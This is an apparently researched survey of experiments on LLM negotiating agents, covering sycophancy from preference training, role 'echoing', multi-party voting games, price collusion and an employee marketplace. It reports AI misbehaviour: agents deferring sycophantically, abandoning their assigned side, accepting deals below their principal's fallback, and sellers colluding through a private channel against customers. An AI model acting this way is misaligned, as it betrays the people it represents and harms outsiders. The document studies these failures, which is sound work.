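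In Eom and Khandwekar's study, the agreement rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean when Qwen3.7 Flash played both buyer and seller, but with only 12 items the true difference could be close to zero. They translated the instructions as well as the conversation, so the instruction to hold firm on price may read as milder in Korean. Both agents always used the same language, so we can't tell whether the buyer or the seller caused the change. The study compares models under translated prompts and is not evidence about Korean or English speakers.

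### Why models might be accommodating

One possible cause is that developers train models to give answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. This can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

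Shapira and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when this happens. An example with invented numbers shows the steps:

1. A user states a mistaken belief. Before preference training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time.
2. When people compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the one that agrees 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this preference into a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.
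3. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. At a strength of 1, the odds of agreeing become 1.5 times as high, and the model agrees 39% of the time. At a strength of 3, it agrees 59% of the time.

More generally, if p is the original chance of agreeing, a small amount of training changes it by approximately:

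β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Preference training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user, and reduces it when corrections receive higher rewards. A mild bias among the people comparing answers can become a strong one in the model.

This result concerns a user's factual beliefs, so it is only indirectly relevant to bargaining. A model trained to please its user might just as well bargain harder on that user's behalf. But the software often gives the model the counterpart's messages as if they came from a user, as in Eom and Khandwekar's experiment, so a habit of deferring to users could benefit the counterpart. None of the negotiation studies tests this explanation directly.

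*Not Just RLHF* (2026) argues that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Another plausible source is pretraining text, in which people often give way to someone who insists. The paper studies question answering rather than negotiation with explicit payoffs.

The same training text contains many examples of people splitting the difference, so models may have learned this norm of fairness too. In the supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyers' shares were closer to an even split than rational bargaining would produce, whichever side was more patient. But fairness cannot explain Shah and colleagues' house sales, in which two models typically gave the buyer the entire surplus while people split it evenly. Imitation of people also does not fully explain the results of another supply-chain experiment, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan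 and colleagues, 2026), in which the models bargained much as people do but were more willing to close a deal.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that preference training has already made models so cooperative that prompting them to be more agreeable has little effect. That fits their results on coding and research tasks but not on price negotiations, where the agreeable prompt nearly doubled the agreement rates of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. However accommodating these models already were, a few adjectives in the prompt could still raise agreement considerably or almost eliminate it. Researchers could test how much of this tendency to accommodate comes from preference training by giving a model the same payoff table before and after that training and comparing its offers.

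## Losing the assigned role in long conversations

A system prompt can make an agent friendly or harsh from its first message, but its influence may weaken as the conversation goes on. In the clearest cases, an agent assigned to book a hotel room ends up writing like the hotel's receptionist. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named this failure. An agent echoes when it abandons its assigned role and speaks or decides as its counterpart would.

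### How an agent drifts

Each time a language model writes a message, it works from its system prompt, which states its role and payoff function once, followed by everything the two agents have written so far. It has no separate store for its goal. If the prompt has 300 words and each message has 60, the conversation is twice as long as the prompt after ten messages, and the counterpart wrote half of it. Length alone does not determine how much each part influences the model, but every new message adds another example of how the parties in this conversation talk.

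Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suggest how one lapse from an assigned role could lead to more. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a user asks for help and an assistant provides it, and each message is labeled as the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, both have been trained as the assistant, so the one playing a customer has had little training in that role. If both also receive the same transcript with the same labels, one model's own messages carry the wrong label. Either problem could lead the customer to offer help instead of asking for it. That message then stays in the transcript, where both models can imitate it.

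In one example, an agent plays a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning. The adviser, also an agent, suggests starting with the client's goals, and the client replies, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" The adviser agrees that a budget would help. Ten messages after suggesting a budget, the client is offering emotional support, and the adviser thanks it. A human adviser would probably have pointed out that the roles had switched, but the agent went along with it.

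Whether agents drift toward their counterparts varies by model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They told one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and asked each for its own view after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutral whichever side they were assigned. GPT models sometimes became more supportive of a statement they were told to oppose, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout.

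An agent's final message also depended on its partner. Ko and Geiping compared each model's final message with the ones that it and its partner usually wrote when each debated a copy of itself. On a scale from 0 (the model's own usual ending) to 1 (its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano moved an average of 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. The debates had no payoffs, so the agents lost nothing by conceding.

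### How often agents echo

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had a customer agent and a seller agent negotiate a hotel booking, a car sale or a supply contract. Each agent's prompt contained its role, its instructions and a private payoff function, along with the instruction to "MAXIMIZE your utility score" ("utility" is the study's word for payoff). The agents saw each other's messages but not each other's tools or reasoning.

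The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three versions of the seller. The customers ran on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta models, some at several reasoning settings. This made 66 combinations and more than 2,500 conversations, including a set of medical consultations.

Between 5% and 70% of completed negotiations contained echoing, depending on which model played the customer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, from 64% to 73% across the three kinds of deal. GPT-5's rates ranged from 2% to 10%, and GPT-4.1's from 5% to 13%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Customers echoed more than sellers, which fits the idea that chat models have little practice as customers. In the medical consultations, only GPT-5, the Gemini 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B echoed, at rates of 2% to 30%.

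More capable models were not always better at staying in role. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, echoed in 11.5% of negotiations, far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that reasoned step by step echoed in 32.8% of negotiations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models' private reasoning rarely included a check on which side they represented, so more reasoning would not necessarily help.

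These rates come from another language model, GPT-4o, which read each completed conversation and reported whether either agent had written something better suited to the other's role. Human reviewers then labelled a sample split evenly between conversations with and without a reported echo. They agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time, or 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that discounts agreement by chance. (The study gives the sample as 150 conversations, but its percentages fit a sample of 90.)

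Other models reported echoing more often. On the same set of conversations, GPT-4o reported it in 28.0% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often echoing occurs, and a difference between 5% and 10% means little.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the others. These averages suggest that many echoes came near the end of a negotiation, perhaps after the parties had agreed on a price. The late start also fits the idea that a growing transcript weakens the prompt's effect, although longer conversations also give agents more chances to slip. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did echo, they started earlier, around turns 3 and 4.

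### What happened to the deals

The agents completed the task in 93.2% of conversations, so the loss of assigned roles was not visible in the agreement rate. Applying the study's payoff function to its own examples gives a better idea of whether the deals were worse.

In the hotel negotiation, the customer wants one night in a room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for up to $150. The customer gains 1 point for each dollar below $150 and loses 1 for each dollar above. Wi-Fi adds 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout add 3 each. The hotel gains 0.1 points for each dollar of profit and 1 point for each extra amenity it sells. It also gets bonuses for completing the booking and selling a larger bed.

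In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer and GPT-4o played the hotel. The hotel said late checkout would raise the price by $20 to $160 and asked whether to proceed. The customer answered, "I've saved that offer for you," described the room and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel then booked the room at $160.

In another conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the customer and GPT-5 the hotel. The hotel offered $145 with breakfast and late checkout, or $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. After the customer took the room at $140 and the hotel confirmed the booking, the customer wrote as if it were the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

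If both customers had the payoff function above, they scored as follows:

| | Room at $160 | Room at $140 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −10 | +10 |
| Wi-Fi | +5 | +5 |
| Breakfast | 0 | +3 |
| Late checkout | +3 | +3 |
| Customer's payoff | −2 | 21 |
| When the customer echoed | Before the booking | After the booking |

The $160 deal was poor. Without late checkout, the room would have cost $140 and given the customer 15 points. The customer lost 20 points on price to get an amenity worth 3 points, and the hotel gained at most 3 points by selling it. But the echo may not have caused the loss, since agents that stay in role also accept bad packages. The $140 deal was good, and the echo came too late to affect it.

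In a car sale, switching roles even helped the customer. The seller offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller agreed to this $1,000 reduction. In a supply negotiation, the customer strayed further from its role. The seller had no details of the battery cells the customer wanted, so the customer wrote a formal proposal to supply 100,000 of them itself for $320,000.

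Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of the deals "varied substantially" within a single set-up, but they do not compare payoffs with and without echoing. Their view that echoing leads to worse terms therefore rests on examples. Because the agents had numerical payoff functions, researchers could make this comparison for each pair of models, counting echoes before the agreement separately from those after it. They would also need to control for the difficulty of the negotiation, since harder negotiations may last longer and end in poorer deals.

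Some of these agents may have mistaken the counterpart for the person they were working for, rather than copying the counterpart's phrases. The customer had a tool for saving offers, so "I've saved that offer for you" could be a report meant for that person but sent to the hotel by mistake. In its private reasoning, one Gemini 2.5 Pro customer planned to pass details "back to the user", although only the hotel would read its message. An agent that treats the hotel as its client could plausibly start serving the hotel's interests, which would be a more serious failure than copying its phrases.

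### Keeping agents in role

The prompts may have added to the confusion. One version introduces the agent only as "a customer agent", which could also mean a customer service worker. The customer's instructions also include "increase the value for the booking", which sounds like advice to a seller.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three levels of detail:

- The minimal prompt named the role.
- The behavioural prompt also told the agent to act as someone who needed a room and wanted the best value.
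- The identity-boundary prompt added that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of negotiations at every level of detail in the role description, so a vague description cannot be the main cause for that model. More detail had mixed effects on the OpenAI models.

Reminding the agent of its role during the conversation backfired. Every few turns, the researchers added a reminder to the agent's latest message in its history. The agent copied the reminder into a message to the hotel, as if it were part of its normal writing, and still sounded like hotel staff.

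Requiring a fixed format worked better. For each reply, the agent had to describe its role in one field and write its message in another, and the software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to an average of 9% across 24 combinations using GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Comparing this with the earlier averages of over 30% exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining the format with tools. Two of the included models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, already echoed in at most 13% of any kind of deal.

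Human reviewers found no echoing in the advice conversations they sampled from Luo and Laban's tests when the software marked each message in the transcript as coming from the agent itself or from its partner. The tests covered every pairing of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus as client and adviser. With an ordinary transcript, the reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations, depending on the pair. A language model acting as judge still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, which is another reason to be wary of low rates that only a model has checked.

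The same change might do little for the Salesforce agents. Each already seems to have had its own copy of the history, with its own messages labelled as the assistant's, so mislabelled messages are unlikely to have caused their echoing.

Current negotiating agents may echo more or less often than either study suggests. The models in the Salesforce study date from 2025 or earlier. Luo and Laban's measurements are newer, but they cover advice without payoffs, and one of their three models, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024.

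A program could also take the place of the missing human supervisor. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained an outside agent to watch another agent and intervene when it strayed from its goal. On question-answering tasks that required search, this raised the average score by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. They did not test it on negotiations, where the supervisor would also have to distinguish a sensible concession from one made because the agent had strayed from its goal.

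### Sliding into mutual praise

Two agents can also lose track of their task by encouraging each other. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model, with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies usually began by discussing philosophy, then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with spiritual phrases, emoji or blank messages.

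When the copies could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, once they had thanked each other but before they reached the spiritual stage. Even in automated safety tests where the model had a specific task or role, the pattern appeared within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

Other companies' models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages without a task. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite settled into spiritual or symbolic exchanges within the first half of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

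Agents also drifted from their roles in a working business. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one Claude agent ran a small office shop, and another acted as its chief executive and set its sales targets. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". They once celebrated reaching $527 as an achievement "beyond all existence". Firmer prompting eventually stopped these conversations.

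The executive was also lenient about money. It approved about eight requests for generous treatment of customers for every one it denied. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Both agents ran on the same model, so the executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

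None of these conversations was a scored negotiation. The copies talking freely had no payoffs, and the shop's two agents were on the same side, so neither lost a deal because of their praise. The executive's leniency did cost the shop money, but Anthropic does not attribute it to the nightly chats.

Most of the negotiations in these experiments also end long before turn 30, because the agents stop talking once they sign a deal. Mutual praise therefore seems a greater risk for agents that stay in contact afterward, for example to manage a long-running contract.

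## Agreements among three or more parties

A negotiation can involve several parties without producing a group agreement. In AgenticPay's larger markets, each contract binds one buyer and one seller, and either can refuse it. In a group agreement, a voting rule can bind a party that voted against the deal, so an agent can follow its payoff function perfectly and still leave its principal worse off than if the talks had failed.

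### How a majority can leave one party worse off

Suppose three towns are deciding whether to build a shared swimming pool. Without an agreement, each gets 40 points from a small pool of its own. Four plans are available:

| Plan | Town A | Town B | Town C | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool in A, B pays most | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Pool in B, C pays most | 60 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Pool in C, A pays most | 20 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
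| Central site, equal costs | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

The central site is the only plan that gives every town more than its fallback value, and it has the largest joint surplus. But under majority rule, it loses to any of the other three plans. For example, Towns A and C both prefer a pool in A, which gives them 70 and 60 points instead of 55. Town B votes against that plan and ends up with 20 points, half of what it would have had without a deal.

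A and C have enough votes to pass the plan, but their coalition is not secure either. C can do better by joining B and putting the pool in C. A can then win B over by offering to put the pool in B, and C can respond by offering A the first plan again. Each of the three plans loses to one of the others, so the result depends on who makes which proposal and when the voting stops.

If C has a veto, it will block the pool in B. The pool in C then beats both remaining plans, giving C 70 points and A only 20. A veto protects the party that holds it but can leave another party worse off. If all three towns have a veto, only the central site can pass, but any town can stop the project, including one that secretly wants it to fail. The experiments below use a compromise in which a deal can pass despite one objection.

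Under majority rule, a good fallback can also hurt the party that has it. A proposer who needs only some of the votes may leave that party out because it would demand a larger share. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reviews experiments with people, including one in which Miller, Montero and Vanberg found that proposers more often excluded the player who would get more without a deal. Advertising a good alternative is a sensible tactic against one counterpart, but an agent that does so under majority rule might be left out of the coalition.

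### A six-party game with two vetoes

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) adapted a classroom negotiation exercise for language models. A company proposes a project, such as an airport, and another party funds it. The other four parties include some that would benefit, some that want restrictions (such as environmentalists), and some whose lives or work the project would disrupt.

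The six parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible packages. Each party has a secret payoff table with a maximum of 100 points, and a minimum score it should accept. A package passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder, both of which have a veto. About 55 packages pass.

The company opens with its ideal package. The agents then take 24 turns in a shuffled order, four each, and see only the six most recent messages. The company then makes a final proposal, and the researchers check whether it meets each party's minimum instead of having the agents vote.

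Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the agents' goals with a weighted sum:

f(x) = w × (own payoff from x) + Σ wⱼ × (estimated payoff of party j from x)

A cooperative agent, which the study calls "compromising", gives its own payoff no more weight than anyone else's. Suppose one package is worth 80 points to the agent and 40 to each of the other five parties, while another is worth 60 to the agent and 55 to each of the others. With equal weights, the totals are 280 and 335, so the agent should propose the second package. A greedy agent gives its own payoff far more weight. If that weight is 20, the weighted totals are 1,800 and 1,475, so the agent should propose the first.

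An adversarial agent does best if there is no deal, because its fallback is worth more than 100 points. Its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose but others might support. The researchers name the target in one version and let the agent choose it in another.

The agents receive these goals as descriptions, without the weights, and the cooperative prompt asks them to accommodate one another.

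With GPT-4 playing all six cooperative parties, the final proposal passed in 81% of games but met all six parties' minimums in only 33%. In the other 48%, the deal passed but left one party below its minimum. At some point in every game, the company had proposed a package that would have passed, so in about a fifth of games it moved away from a passing deal before the final proposal.

The prompts also guided the agents through several steps of private reasoning. Removing the instruction to infer the other parties' preferences lowered the pass rate from 81% to 60%. GPT-4 rarely proposed packages that scored below its own minimum, but about a fifth or more of GPT-3.5's proposals did. GPT-3.5's low success rate, at most 20%, therefore reflects poor arithmetic as well as difficulty satisfying the other parties.

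### What a reproduction confirmed and questioned

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with other models. The table compares these models' pass rates with the original GPT-4 results. The reproduction ran 20 games per condition, so each game accounts for five percentage points of a pass rate.

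| Instructions | GPT-4, original | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One party seeking restrictions is greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| The company is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two beneficiaries are greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| One adversary, which chooses its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| One adversary with a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

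The reproduction confirmed that agents adopt these roles and that the roles affect who gains. Greedy agents got higher payoffs than they did when cooperative, and a party ended up with less when the adversary was told to target it. A greedy company lowered the pass rate for all three models, though only by two games for GPT-4o mini. The company has a veto and makes the final proposal, so its greed is hard for the others to work around.

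However, greed and sabotage did not consistently reduce agreement. GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose in four of the six variants. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy party may lead the others to concede earlier or form broader coalitions. If so, the pass rate rose because the other parties were too accommodating. With two greedy beneficiaries, 95% of GPT-4o mini's deals passed but only 5% met all six minimums, so 90% of games left one party worse off than it would have been with no deal.

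The reproduction's main criticism is that the games do not rank models reliably. Mistral-Small passed 80% of the original games but none in another scenario, where GPT-4o mini passed 55% and Qwen2.5-72B passed 80%. Results also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o mini's pass rate ranged from 5% to 65% across 16 combinations of the private reasoning steps, and its best result came with all the steps removed.

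The games were also less varied than they appeared. All five original scenarios were construction projects, and so were ten new ones the researchers generated with the original prompt. Most apparent leaks of secret scores came from formatting errors that exposed the agents' private notes. The original scoring code lowered the company's minimum by ten points and sometimes counted an earlier proposal as the final one. Both errors could have inflated the GPT-4 results, so small differences between the table's columns mean little.

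As a baseline for comparison with the models, a simple program has each party in turn change options at random, keeping changes that benefit it, until the package meets its own minimum. The program doesn't try to infer what the other parties want, yet it passed 63% of the original games and satisfied all six parties in 47%. GPT-4 passed more often but satisfied all six parties less often.

Models trained to reason step by step were much better at finding deals that satisfied every party. Llama 3.3 70B reached a passing deal in 60% of games but never satisfied all six parties. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning reached a passing deal in 90% of games and satisfied all six parties in 65%. Only 12 of the 720 packages were acceptable to everyone, so this is good evidence that reasoning helps agents search for deals as well as check them.

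### Accepting less than the fallback value

In TASMAN, a framework by Sarker and colleagues, the agents vote on packages, so they can accept one they should reject. In one game, a delivery company, Chicago's transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board negotiate permits for freight hubs. The safety board's role is to obstruct covertly, and its fallback is worth more to it than any possible deal. Prompts make two of the other parties hard bargainers and the remaining two pragmatic deal-makers.

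Five parties, four of them honest, negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Between eight and ten of these give every honest party at least its fallback value. In each of up to 15 rounds, one party proposes a package and the other four vote without seeing one another's votes. The proposer counts as voting yes, and the first package to get four yes votes is final.

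Sarker and colleagues ran 20 different games ten times for each model. The results without any information about trust were:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Agreement rate | Below-fallback share of agreements | Other agreements, out of 200 games | Honest parties' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 47.0% | 0.0% | 94 | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | 41.5% | 0.0% | 83 | 7.8 |
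| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | 66.5% | 45.9% | 72 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 94.5% | 0.5% | 188 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Yes | 95.5% | 14.7% | 163 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | No | 99.5% | 67.8% | 64 | 4.8 |

In a below-fallback agreement, a party votes for a deal worth less to it than its fallback, unlike town B, which voted no and was outvoted. The paper does not say so, but its below-fallback percentages must be shares of agreements, not of all games. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached 199 agreements in 200 games. Its rate of 67.8% is 135 of the 199 agreements, whereas 67.8% of 200 games would be 135.6, which is not a whole number. With reasoning, its rate of 14.7% is 28 of 191 agreements.

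With reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached eight fewer agreements but 99 more deals in which every party got at least its fallback. Gemini failed to reach agreement in over half its games, yet its honest parties earned a larger average surplus than GPT-5.4-Mini's did without reasoning.

The group figures can make individual agents look worse than they are, because one party's mistake is enough to spoil a deal. If each of the four honest parties independently had the same chance of wrongly accepting a final deal, group rates of 67.8% and 14.7% would correspond to individual rates of about 25% and 4%.

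### Calculation or agreeableness

Giving agents more room to reason helps show why they accept bad deals. The extra reasoning should help agents that miscalculate their points, but an agent that tends to be agreeable might accept a bad deal even after adding them up correctly.

The delivery company's payoff table in one game shows how easily an agent could misjudge a package without adding it up. The company's fallback is worth 62 points:

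| Issue | Package 1 | Package 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Community access | 10 (joint favourite) | 2 |
| Workforce | 1 | 11 |
| Where to launch | 10 (favourite) | 8 |
| Noise and environment | 27 | 44 (favourite) |
| Fees and risk | 10 (joint favourite) | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 66 |

The company should reject Package 1, even though it contains the company's favourite option on three issues and its second choice on the most important one. Package 2 is worth accepting, although it contains only one favourite. An agent that only counted its favourites would get both decisions wrong.

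GPT-5.4-Mini had the same roles and instructions with and without reasoning, so the drop in below-fallback deals with reasoning suggests that poor calculation was a larger problem than the instructions to give up points for a deal. DeepSeek's results support this. Its pragmatic agents were also told to give up points for a deal, yet only one of DeepSeek's 189 agreements left a party below its fallback.

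The comparison does not rule out agreeableness, because reasoning may also help a model remember that it should reject bad deals, or resist the other parties' arguments. Even without the reasoning setting, the agents wrote two or three sentences of private notes before voting, and the prompt suggested considering the package's total. Comparing the totals in those notes with the votes would help separate the causes. For example, if an agent wrote "58, below my 62" and still voted yes, an arithmetic error would not explain the vote.

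In the games that ended without a deal, some agents were too demanding. Every game had packages that all four honest parties could accept, but the hard bargainers running on Gemini rejected 72% of proposals worth at least their fallback, and those running on Grok with reasoning rejected 81%. Their prompt told them to reject packages that barely exceeded the fallback unless they had good evidence that the others would concede no more. These failures therefore show the effect of a firm instruction more clearly than any underlying tendency of the models to reject acceptable offers.

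### Identifying an obstructor and outvoting it

A deal in these games fails only if at least two parties reject it, so once the obstructor votes no, any one honest party can block it. In around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores, and up to 48% of Grok's, an honest party had proposed a package good enough for all four honest parties, but one of them bargained hard and rejected it along with the obstructor.

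The hard bargainers recognised that their votes were decisive in only 0.8% of these cases. Some treated the obstructor's expected rejection as proof that the deal would fail anyway. The obstructor could not block a deal alone, but the deal failed when an honest agent also rejected it.

Sarker and colleagues tested whether memories of earlier games would help. After each game, the agents rated how trustworthy each counterpart had been, and carried only the resulting scores into the next. Two of the three rating methods updated the score like this:

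new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest game

A party that starts at 0.5 and receives a rating of 0.2 falls to 0.41, and a second such rating lowers it to about 0.35. In the third method, the model only counted good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and a formula calculated trust from the counts.

By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents gave the obstructor the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. Having these scores did not significantly increase agreement. The researchers then added guidance on using them, which advised agents to seriously consider a reasonable deal backed by trusted parties and to stop trying to persuade a party whose vote they would never win.

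With this guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%, in a second set of games with one hard bargainer and three pragmatic agents. In the main set, the largest gain was 12 points. Gemini rated its counterparts more accurately than Grok but gained less, with no significant improvement in the main set.

Guidance did not raise agreement significantly when the researchers replaced useful scores with random ones or with a score of 0.5 for every party. When they gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had produced, agreement in the second set rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. The unguided agents therefore already had the information they needed.

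This resembles Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, where agents knew their counterparts' priorities but gained little from knowing them. Here, though, Grok used the information better when given a few sentences of advice. The share of proposals designed to pass without the obstructor's vote rose from at most 13% without trust scores to between 41% and 52% with scores and advice. Trust never led the Gemini or Grok agents to accept less than their fallback value.

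### Agreements built one commitment at a time

In the games described so far, nothing is final until the group accepts a whole package. In practice, groups often reach an agreement through a series of smaller deals, each of which limits what the parties can do next. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this process with games in which two parties negotiate at a time, commitments are irreversible, and everyone receives a payoff only at the end.

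Suppose countries A, B and C can each build one section of a flood barrier for 10 points. The completed barrier is worth 30 to each country, but a partial one is worth nothing. If all three build, each gains 20. If A and B commit and C then declines, A and B each lose 10, so they cannot judge their own deal without predicting what C will do.

The benchmark's "real negotiation data" are position papers from a climate exercise in which people played the role of countries. GPT-5.2 converted the papers into games with numerical payoffs. The benchmark tested planning and learning programs that could see everyone's payoffs, so its results do not measure how well language models negotiate.

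Benac and colleagues compared three ways of valuing an incomplete agreement. A party using the first counts only the agreement's immediate payoff. A party using the second assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, so it focuses on the costs of each new commitment. A party using the third expects others to carry out credible threats, so it tries to secure gains early. In five games based on the climate papers, the parties' total payoff rose by an average of 18.9 points with the first method, fell by 82.7 with the second and rose by 26.6 with the third, compared with no negotiation. These estimates are imprecise, especially the one for the large loss.

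No method was best in every type of game. The second method did well when most outcomes were harmful, including when tempting offers led to large penalties later. Exact payoffs for the final outcome would therefore not be enough for a language-model agent to judge whether its next commitment is worthwhile. A series of deals that each looked good at signing could also leave a group below its fallback values.

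### Sellers that agree not to compete

An agreement sometimes benefits all its parties at the expense of people outside it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight competing sellers. Each pays the same wholesale price and tries to maximise its own profit.

Imagine three sellers with a wholesale price of 10 and 30 customers who each buy one unit from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, they split the customers and earn 50 each. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all 30 customers and earns 120, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Competition can push the price down toward 10. If the sellers agree not to go below 15, they keep earning 50 each, and customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed.

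When Anthropic gave the selling agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agents found a profitable agreement and kept to it, which would be a success if measured only by the sellers' payoffs. Including the customers' payoffs would show that much of the sellers' gain came from customers, who had no say in the agreement.

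Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of one model may therefore be poor stand-ins for independent negotiators, since a shared habit can lead them all to keep an agreement or all to break it at once.

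## When the payoff comes from a person instead of a table

Nearly all the agents in the experiments so far got their payoffs from the prompt. An agent that sells someone's old bicycle or finds them a novel has to work out that person's payoffs, usually from a few minutes of conversation. If the deal turns out badly, the agent may have bargained poorly or misjudged what the person wanted.

Suppose Ana values a novel at 10 points, a history book at 6 and a cookbook at 2. After a short chat, her agent wrongly concludes that she likes the history book best. It could trade for any of the three, but it takes the cookbook because someone offers that first. Ana ends up 8 points below the best trade. A perfect negotiator with the same mistaken belief would have got the history book, so 4 of the lost points come from misjudging Ana and the other 4 from trading badly.

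More generally, let U be the person's true payoff function, x* the best available deal for that person, x̂ the deal that looks best to the agent, and x the deal the agent makes. The loss is then:

U(x*) − U(x) = [U(x*) − U(x̂)] + [U(x̂) − U(x)]

The first bracket is the loss from misjudging the person, and the second is the loss from trading poorly. The second can be negative if the agent happens to get something the person likes better than what it was aiming for. The first is zero for an agent that has a payoff table and uses it correctly. With a real person, the researchers don't know U either and have to estimate it from prices, rankings or survey answers.

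### A marketplace for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 marketplace in which Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, and each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then haggled on Slack for a week without checking any deal with the employees. They listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

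Those figures come from one of four markets run in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the one whose deals people later honoured, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The random assignment allows a fair comparison between the models, because keen traders and owners of good items could not choose the stronger one.

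Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice. Anthropic estimated how the price of the same item changed with the model on each side:

price = usual price of the item + adjustment for the market + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B + error

S is 1 if Opus is selling and 0 if Haiku is, and B is the same for the buyer. The results in dollars, compared with a sale between two Haiku agents, are:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
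|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | 0 | −2.45 |
| Opus sells | +2.68 | +0.23 |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price to whichever side had it. If both sides had it, the price would hardly change, but this result depends on the formula's assumption that the two effects add together. The estimates may overstate the advantage, because Opus agents might have been better at picking which deals to pursue.

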